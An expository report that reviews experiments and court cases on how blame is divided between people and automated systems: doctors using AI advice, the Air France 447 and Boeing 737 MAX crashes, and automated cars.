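A doctor who consults an AI system can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Researchers have used mock jurors to test how each mistake affects the doctor's liability. A few of these experiments include a doctor who made the same error without AI, and only those can show whether using AI raised or lowered the doctor's liability.

### How courts decide malpractice

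*AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024) explains that a patient who sues a doctor generally has to prove that the doctor breached the standard of care and that the breach caused harm. The standard of care is what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources. A doctor may therefore owe nothing for a decision that turns out badly if a competent colleague might have made it too, or if the patient would have died anyway.

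Breach is the part of the test closest to blame. A doctor who had a duty and fell short of it is in breach even without bad intentions, much as in the unintentional branch of the path model. AI advice could affect whether a doctor is in breach by changing what a competent doctor would have known or done.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares who decides malpractice cases in the United States and Germany. In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides after hearing medical experts hired by each side. In Germany, the judges take a more active part and routinely appoint an independent doctor as an expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

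Deciding whether a doctor acted reasonably in following or rejecting AI advice is harder than judging a suspicious legal brief. A judge can look up whether a cited case exists, but there is no such check for whether a reasonable doctor would have chosen a particular dose.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following good AI advice. If courts favour standard care, a doctor who departs from it on an AI's recommendation takes a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021).

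Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted Oncology-AI, an approved system that the hospital used routinely. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, and analysed the other 1,356. The results held when they included everyone.

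Tacconelli and colleagues, a team that includes Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples of American and German adults. They also recruited doctors at four German university hospitals and asked them to imagine being the medical expert in the lawsuit. After exclusions they had 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. The average ratings were:

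| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

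In the American ratings from 2020, following the AI raised the average rating by 1.22 points at either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Following the AI therefore counted for nearly twice as much as following ordinary practice. Tobia and colleagues checked whether the averages hid two groups, one that always favored following the AI and another that always favored ordinary practice. The ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, so most people seem to have weighed both considerations.

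The results contradict the 2019 warning. A doctor was no safer rejecting an AI's recommendation of the unusual dose, and in 2020 people rated the doctor who accepted it slightly higher. In 2023 the difference between accepting and rejecting it was not significant among the Americans or in either German group.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard the American results as a successful replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the effect of following the AI shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42, and the effect of standard care from 0.68 to 0.29. The new questionnaire worded the rating slightly differently, and a different company recruited the participants, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. Even so, the 2020 figures are a poor guide to the current size of the effects.

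The German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They also gave the AI's recommendation more weight, rating a doctor who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. German laypeople gave more weight to the standard of care. If court-appointed experts think like the doctors in this sample, German courts would be no harder on doctors who follow AI than American juries are. That assumption is very uncertain, because the doctors were volunteers from academic hospitals who may not have had the specialist and courtroom experience of real expert witnesses.

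All of these ratings concern a single cancer case and a hospital's own approved system. A doctor who asked a general chatbot for a dose might get much less sympathy.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors with the best ratings had followed advice that proved wrong for the patient, while the others had rejected advice that would presumably have worked. The experiment therefore shows that people judge a doctor more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for following a mistaken one. It can't show whether people judge either doctor more or less harshly than one who never consulted an AI, because neither team's study included such a doctor.

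### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, who researches radiology at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025 in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

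Bernstein's team randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One version never mentioned AI. In the others the radiologist used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. In the case of the missed brain bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was:

- about 56% when the story did not mention AI
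- 50% when the AI also missed the bleed
- about 33% when the AI also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong
- 73% when the AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed

The radiologist was therefore much worse off for overruling a correct AI than for making the same mistake alone. The chest case was similar. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

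The evidence that a shared mistake protects the radiologist is weaker. The 1,300 people were divided among five conditions, and with only about 260 in each, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 17-point penalty for overruling the AI is too large to be explained that way.

Bernstein thinks people expect AI to be almost infallible, "magic" in his words, and so find it hard to excuse a doctor who disagrees with it. Participants did become more lenient once they learned that the AI made mistakes, which supports his view. But the path model suggests a simpler explanation that would also apply to a human adviser: an alert makes the harm easier for the radiologist to foresee and prevent. A radiologist who dismissed a colleague's correct warning might be judged just as harshly. Bernstein's team did not test a human second opinion, so some or all of the "AI penalty" may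 be a penalty for ignoring a warning.

Jurors also see the alert in hindsight. Suppose an AI system marks 100 scans as showing a bleed, and 80 of those alerts are false. A radiologist who rejects all 80 false alerts and one real one has caught 19 of the 20 real bleeds, but the jury hears only about the one the radiologist missed. Without the error rate, a juror can't tell this careful radiologist from one who ignores the system.

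Radiologists may well reject correct AI alerts fairly often. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, asked about an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Fewer than a fifth thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

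### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether a change in routine would reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged the missed brain bleed again, and in every version the AI had flagged it. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it. Either way, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed.

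When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. This experiment used the same case as the 2025 one, and the results for a single reading were almost the same (73% in 2025), so a cautious comparison between them is reasonable. The comparison suggests that reading the scan twice reduced the share of people siding with the patient to about what it would have been if the radiologist had not used AI.

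People were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist had made the same mistake both times. This fits the path model if they saw the second reading as extra care. They may also have thought that a doctor who had formed an independent opinion was entitled to stand by it. The researchers did not investigate the reasons, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The health-care journal AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

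Many radiologists don't have time to read every scan twice. The alternative is to defer to the AI and order more tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are already serious enough to discourage radiologists from doing it, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up.

### Older experiments with computer aids

Psychologists studied the same question long before modern AI, using simpler programs and scoring rules that help doctors reach a diagnosis. For *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to read about a doctor whose patient had come to harm. The doctor had either agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, rejected its advice, or not used one.

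Participants found the doctor less at fault when he had agreed with the aid or deferred to it than when he had worked alone. When he had rejected its advice, they found him about as much at fault as when he had no aid. The medical students, like the German doctors, were more forgiving of a fellow professional. They judged the doctor less harshly than the undergraduates did, but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers.

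The 2006 experiment found that following the aid protected doctors and defying it brought no penalty, whereas the 2025 experiment found a penalty for defying the AI and at most weak protection for agreeing with it. Part of the difference may be that an ordinary diagnostic program in 2006 probably seemed easier to ignore than a system that people imagine to be nearly perfect. The studies also measured different things, since Pezzo and Pezzo asked participants to rate fault, while Bernstein's participants had to decide for one side.

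A more realistic test found even less. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, filmed a malpractice trial about possible appendicitis and sent one of eight versions on DVD to each of 1,000 adults eligible for jury service. In some versions the doctor had used the Alvarado score, a points system for judging how likely appendicitis is.

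Using the score did not affect whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. They cared about whether the decision to operate fitted the patient's symptoms. The score mattered only to jurors who had already found against the doctor. They wanted a harsher punishment if he had gone against it than if he had followed it. A filmed trial gives jurors much more to think about than a short written case, so one detail is less likely to sway them. Real trials are longer still, so the 17-point penalty in the 2025 experiment may be larger than any a radiologist would face in court. But an alert that names what the doctor missed is stronger evidence than a score, and the patient's lawyer would mention it often.

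### What patients think of doctors who use computers

Doctors who use computer aids may lose patients' good opinion even if they gain some protection from blame. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes et al., 2007), students who played patients with a possible ankle fracture or blood clot thought less of doctors who used a computer aid.

*Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) reported later experiments that compared doctors who diagnosed alone, with a computer aid, or with advice from an expert colleague. This separated the effect of the computer from the effect of asking for help. People rated the unaided doctor significantly higher than the one who used the computer, but not higher than the one who asked a colleague. Dislike of the doctor who used the computer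 was strongest among people who believed that their health depended mainly on their own actions.

Patients were less likely to hold doctors responsible for a bad outcome if the doctors had used a computer aid, according to AuntMinnie's *Patients may react negatively to CDS systems*, a trade report on Shaffer's work. Pezzo and Pezzo had found something similar in their first experiment, with 59 undergraduates, where a computer aid made a correct diagnosis seem less impressive and a wrong one less bad. This matches the finding that AI assistants reduced drivers' credit for avoiding a crash more than their blame for having one.

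The older results on reputation have held up with modern AI, though the effect is small. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. The advertisement either did not mention AI or mentioned that the doctor used it for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, the doctor's competence was rated 3.85 on average without AI and 3.66 with AI for diagnosis. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to 3.16. Even mentioning AI for paperwork lowered every rating.

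People who already know their doctor may react differently from people who see only an advertisement, which gives them almost nothing else to judge the doctor by. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally said that their doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion, and some took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. None of these ratings of AI-using doctors involved a mistake, so they measure trust and perceived competence rather than blame.

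### Why real cases offer so little comparison

Medicine has nothing like Charlotin's database of court decisions about false citations. In a review published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research, the law professor Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked at 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries in detail. Because there were so few cases about AI itself, they included decisions about ordinary software, and some that had nothing to do with health care. In *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, a Stanford Health Policy interview about the review, Mello described the courts' signals about AI as "pretty faint". In November 2026, experts told Bettelheim that there were still few established precedents.

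Claims against doctors often take three to five years to develop, according to the insurer The Doctors Company in *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising*, so an error that a radiologist made with AI in 2025 may not produce a result until 2028 or later. Most claims also settle out of court and leave no public record. By contrast, a judge can discover a lawyer's false citations within weeks and has to explain any sanction in writing.

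Suing a doctor over AI advice is also difficult because the patient must show that the doctor's decision to follow or reject it was unreasonable. A system may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, and its reasoning is hard to inspect, so it is hard to prove that the doctor should have foreseen the error.

Many records exist of doctors' errors in general. CRICO (2025), a malpractice insurer, reports that a national claims database holds more than 12,000 cases about diagnosis that closed between 2015 and 2024, with losses of about $4 billion, or roughly $330,000 a case. But in 2024 only 1.8% of American doctors reported being sued in the previous year, and most claims never establish fault, according to the American Medical Association's *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb*. To compare doctors with and without AI, researchers would need claims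 files that record whether the doctor used it, what it advised and whether the doctor agreed.

Medical boards' disciplinary orders could serve the same purpose if they recorded those details. Reports of faulty medical devices are less promising because they cover only cases involving a device, with no matching cases in which a doctor worked without one. The American regulator also oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

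The few lawsuits made public mostly concern who besides the doctor should pay. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a contract creates something close to a moral crumple zone in law, since it makes the doctor responsible whatever part the software played.

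Bettelheim cites a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* in which Johns Hopkins University researchers noted that the public, too, consistently saw doctors as more liable than the AI's seller, the hospital that adopted it or the regulator. The researchers thought this unfair and attributed it to a belief that doctors control how they use the technology. In November 2026 the American Medical Association asked for laws to protect doctors who harm a patient while using an AI product as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by any AI they require doctors to use.

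Some disputes over AI medical advice involve no doctor. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. CBS News (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. A court that accepted this argument might have to measure a chatbot, acting alone, against a doctor's standard of care, with money at stake.

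### Three kinds of error

A doctor who overrules an AI that was right probably faces more blame than one who made the same mistake without AI. Bernstein's results are the strongest evidence for this, although Pezzo and Pezzo found no extra blame in 2006 and the filmed trial found a difference only in the severity of the punishment. The extra blame is smaller when jurors know that the radiologist read the scan before seeing the alert, or that the AI often raises false alarms. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals store the AI's findings with the images, so the alert may stay on record permanently.

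A doctor who follows an AI that was wrong probably faces less blame than an unaided doctor, but only the 2006 study compared the two directly. The dose experiments support this indirectly, because people thought it more reasonable to follow the AI than to reject it. Lawyers who trusted a chatbot's citations got no comparable protection, except where the court required bad faith. This may be because anyone can look up a case, while a doctor often has no quick way to check a plausible recommendation. If so, the protection should weaken when the AI's mistake is obvious, but none of these experiments varied how obvious the mistake was. Terranova and colleagues would hold a doctor or hospital responsible for passively accepting a wrong output.

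When a doctor and an AI independently miss the same abnormality, the doctor fares about as well with jurors as one who used no AI, or slightly better. Jurors may take the AI's miss as a sign that the abnormality was hard to see. That would also explain why the share of jurors siding with the patient fell to a third when they learned how often the AI misses abnormalities. This drop is strange, though, if doctors should be more careful with an unreliable tool.

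These differences concern blame after a patient has been harmed, but the risk of losing a lawsuit also depends on how often harm occurs, as Tobia and colleagues stress. Suppose that following the AI would harm 10% of similar patients and that jurors would find the doctor liable in 40% of those cases. The doctor's own choice would harm only 5%, but jurors would find the doctor liable in 60% of those cases. Following the AI then carries a 4% risk of losing a lawsuit, and overruling it carries a 3% risk. When a doctor has good reason to think the AI is wrong, disagreeing with it is still safer for both doctor and patient. Doctors are most tempted to defer to the AI when they are only slightly more likely to be right, or when agreeing with it means ordering another test that costs them nothing.

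## Aircraft accidents blamed on pilots or on automation

A radiologist can ignore an AI's answer and still read the scan, but airline pilots have less freedom because the automation is usually already flying the aircraft when something goes wrong. The automation in the accidents described here was conventional software that followed rules written by engineers. It did not use machine learning and could not make things up as a chatbot does. The accidents are still useful to study because investigators and courts spent years working out what the machine, the crew and the companies had each contributed. They also show how blame changes when a maker has not told users how its system can fail.

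### Causes without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings to assign blame to be separate from the safety investigation. This separation gives crews and companies less reason to hide things from investigators, as do schemes that protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

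In terms of the path model, investigators establish only that something went wrong and what caused it. Courts, prosecutors and reporters also ask who had a duty to prevent the accident and who could have foreseen it. When investigators list "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes of a crash, they are describing what moved the aircraft, but many readers will think they are blaming the pilot.

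### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with less protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. The copilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude, which neither had practised in flight.

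The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. They had noticed that the speed readings were wrong, yet neither called for the procedure for that failure. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the trouble began.

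The automation did little to help the pilots. The screen showed no message that the computers had detected conflicting speed readings. The crossbars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and returned several times. The stall warning depended on the measured angle between the wings and the airflow, and the software discarded that measurement whenever the speed reading fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop during a deep stall and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

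The BEA summarises the accident as a sequence of six events, of which one is the conflict between the speed readings and five are things the crew did or failed to do. That list alone would probably lead a reader to blame the pilots, but the BEA attributes the crew's behaviour to their lack of training, the missing message, a stall warning with nothing on the displays to confirm it, and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents with iced probes. It concluded that the design of the warning and the usual training of airline pilots do not reliably produce the right reaction. If so, another crew might well have made the same mistakes, which is a reason to blame this one less.

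Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes, and the first aircraft received the new model two days before the crash. The European regulator, EASA, had studied the icing incidents and decided not to require the change.

### The case against Airbus and Air France

French courts reversed course more than once on whether to hold Airbus and Air France criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. According to the Paris court of appeal's timeline (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, the appeal court sent both companies to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted them in April 2023. The trial judges found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the appeal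 court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

In the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the judges found that Airbus should have provided an on-screen message explaining the failure in its first seconds, and a procedure for recovering from a stall. They also faulted the company for classing the loss of airspeed readings as "major" rather than "dangerous", which kept EASA from ordering corrective action, and for being slow to tell airlines what it knew. They found that Air France had trained its pilots poorly and made too little use of its own crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault had contributed indirectly, but certainly, to the deaths. They rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

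Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". If that phrase is about causes, it is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, since the aircraft would not have stalled if the copilot had kept the nose down. It makes more sense as a judgment about fault, in which the pilots' actions were the last in a series of events that other people should have stopped.

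*Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, says the trial exposed a large difference between the crash report, which focused mainly on the pilots, and the wider chain of causes that the court described. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the BEA had also criticised the missing message, the training, the handling of earlier incidents and the assumptions behind the "major" rating. The judges mainly added that these things were negligent, which Annex 13 prevented the BEA from saying.

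The victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The French pilots' union SNPL (2026), which had joined the case as a civil party, had always considered it unacceptable to hold the pilots solely responsible. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and a lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial was possible. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. The case therefore remains a poor guide to how French courts divide fault between a crew and a manufacturer.

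Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person killed. In September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same amount for a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Because the maximum is so low, the size of the fine does not indicate how much the judges blamed each company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

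Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on each flight a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. When the aircraft seemed close to a stall, the program tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used only one of the MAX's two airflow-angle sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor was enough to set it off. Each time the pilots reversed the tilt with the switches on their control columns, MCAS paused for a few seconds and then acted again if the false reading persisted. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than twenty times before they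 lost control.

Pilots could stop the unwanted tail movement by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, a long-standing procedure. Another Lion Air crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had presented the MAX as an update to the 737 family that would need little extra pilot training, according to an Associated Press story carried by Audacy.

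After the Lion Air crash, people could therefore argue that the crew should have coped. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots of the procedure, and described MCAS to them by name only afterwards. Some people still blamed the crews after the Ethiopian crash. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, US congressman Sam Graves argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation.

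The Ethiopian crash had already weakened that argument. The crew cut the power to the tail, as the bulletin advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. Ethiopian investigators later judged Boeing's training for MAX pilots "inadequate", according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX : Boeing condamné au civil* (2026).

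The US Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS, which mentions the pilots but traces the cause back to the manufacturer. This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the faulty sensor and the decision to rely on only one sensor. The Ethiopian pilots had also received the bulletin, so they were better informed than the Lion Air crew.

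### The American cases against Boeing

In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the U.S. aviation regulator, the FAA, about changes to MCAS. The charge concerned deceit, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Boeing had caused the deaths. The department agreed the same day to postpone the prosecution, and Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

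The agreement did not hold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a record of the case, lists the stages that followed:

- In October 2022 the court ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the victims' relatives, who therefore counted as crime victims.
- In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud.
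- In December 2024 the court rejected a proposed guilty plea.
- In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November the court dismissed the charge.

The Fifth Circuit put the 2025 agreement's cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion plus remedial work. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit the company. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025), but concluded that he could not block a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The victims' families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene and lost in March 2026. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

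Families did better in the civil courts. Boeing settled most of their lawsuits, and juries decided some of the rest. A jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of a 24-year-old who died on the Ethiopian flight, and another awarded $29 million in August to the family of Michael Ryan, a United Nations worker, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time.

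### Who paid, and for what

Every pilot in these cases died, so the lack of sanctions against them is not evidence of leniency. To learn whether authorities punish crews more readily than manufacturers, researchers would need to study accidents in which the pilots survived and could lose their licences or stand trial.

The size of the payments did not match the seriousness of the verdicts either. Airbus and Air France were convicted of manslaughter and owe €225,000 each in fines. Boeing avoided a conviction and accepted an agreement worth thousands of times as much. A negotiated payment reflects not only blame, as a conviction does, but also what each side thinks would happen at trial.

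Blame moved from the MAX crews to Boeing within months, but it took almost 17 years for a criminal court to blame Airbus and Air France more than the pilots of flight 447. One likely reason is that MCAS worked against the MAX pilots' control inputs, whereas on flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and a copilot's own inputs caused the stall. Two MAX crashes within five months also made it hard to believe that both crews were simply bad at their jobs. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone may describe the early reaction to flight 447, but it fits the later judgments less well.

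Another reason is what the pilots could have known. Boeing had not told MAX pilots about MCAS before the first crash. The crew of flight 447 knew that an autopilot could disconnect, and there was a procedure for unreliable speed readings, but Airbus and Air France had not passed on enough of what they had learned from earlier incidents. The path model predicts that both omissions would lead people to put less blame on the crews and more on the companies, because blame depends partly on what each could have foreseen.

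The pilots in the Ethiopian crash knew more about the software than the Lion Air pilots had, which on its own should have increased the blame on them, yet criticism of Boeing grew. Boeing also knew more by then, because it had seen the software help destroy one aircraft, and it had kept the others flying while it worked on a correction. A manufacturer that could have removed a danger may still be blamed even if it warned users.

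The consultant who pasted in a chatbot's false reference has a weaker excuse than the MAX pilots, because chatbot makers warn users that answers may be wrong. The council could have a better excuse for relying on its automatic report-writer if the seller knew that the system made up studies and did not tell the council.

### Judging a pilot and an autopilot for the same error

There seems to be no sound experiment in which people judge a pilot and an autopilot for the same mistake. The closest experiment, reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), concerns cars. Researchers recruited 786 Americans in 2017 and randomly assigned them to read about a car with two drivers, one who drove and one who monitored and could intervene. Each driver was either a human or a machine, which gave four pairings. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame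 for a pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it.

The arrangement resembles that in a cockpit, where one pilot flies and the other monitors, but the ratings may not apply to pilots. Most people can imagine driving a car, but few know what a pilot can do in a minute without reliable speed readings. People may also expect more of a trained professional than of an ordinary driver.

The crew and the automation did not make the same error in either accident, so the accidents cannot show whether people would blame them differently for the same error. The autopilot on flight 447 handed over control, and the copilot then stalled the aircraft. MCAS is easier to turn into a fair test. One group of participants could read that software pushed the nose down more than twenty times because of a false sensor reading. Another could read that a copilot did so because of the same reading, while the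 captain kept pulling the nose back up. Readers might excuse the copilot's first push as an honest mistake, but by the twentieth they would probably want to know why the copilot had not listened to the captain. They would not expect MCAS to listen, so they might instead ask why Boeing built it to keep pushing.

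## Road crashes with human and automated drivers

Several experiments have compared human and automated drivers that made the same error. Automated cars have also killed and injured people, so the experimental results can be compared with real penalties.

### A person and a machine in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) reports five experiments, the first with two drivers in one car. With Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the machine steers and the person monitors, while with Toyota's Guardian the person steers and the machine monitors.

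In one story, the main driver keeps to a safe course until the monitoring driver wrongly swerves and kills a pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher than the main driver on 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death. Whether a person or a machine made the mistake made no reliable difference.

In the other story, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing. Both have now made a mistake, and participants gave the person more blame than the machine. The size of the gap varied widely:

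| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Short story in which the car hits five people instead of one | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Realistic newspaper article, national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine emphasise that the result held in every experiment and in 33 of the 40 demographic groups they compared in the national sample, so its direction seems dependable. But the gap was smallest, at 2.6 points out of 100, in the largest sample, the only one chosen to represent the American population. A gap that small would rarely change anyone's verdict.

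The gap arises because people blame the machine less when a person is also involved. In the first experiment, a machine that steered into the pedestrian scored 68 when another machine was monitoring it and 57 when a person was. In the second, a car with no other driver scored 76. The machine's score was 60 when a person monitored it and 49 when it monitored a person.

### A machine driving alone

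Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, studied cars with only one driver, either a person or a machine. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 people, each participant read five or six stories about a driver's mistake that ended in a crash. For any one participant, the driver was always a person or always a machine. Some situations were simple and some were complex. The second experiment added novel situations, which a driver would rarely have met before.

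People blamed machines more than humans overall in both experiments, but the difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the kind of driver did. In the second experiment, the average blame per story for both kinds of driver combined was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The extra blame for machines was clear in novel and complex situations but uncertain in simple ones.

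These results are evidence against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect machines not to make mistakes. Participants rated the machine slightly more likely to make a mistake than the human (5.35 against 5.02), though they did so after reading about several crashes. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while considering them worse drivers. People who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which fits that explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

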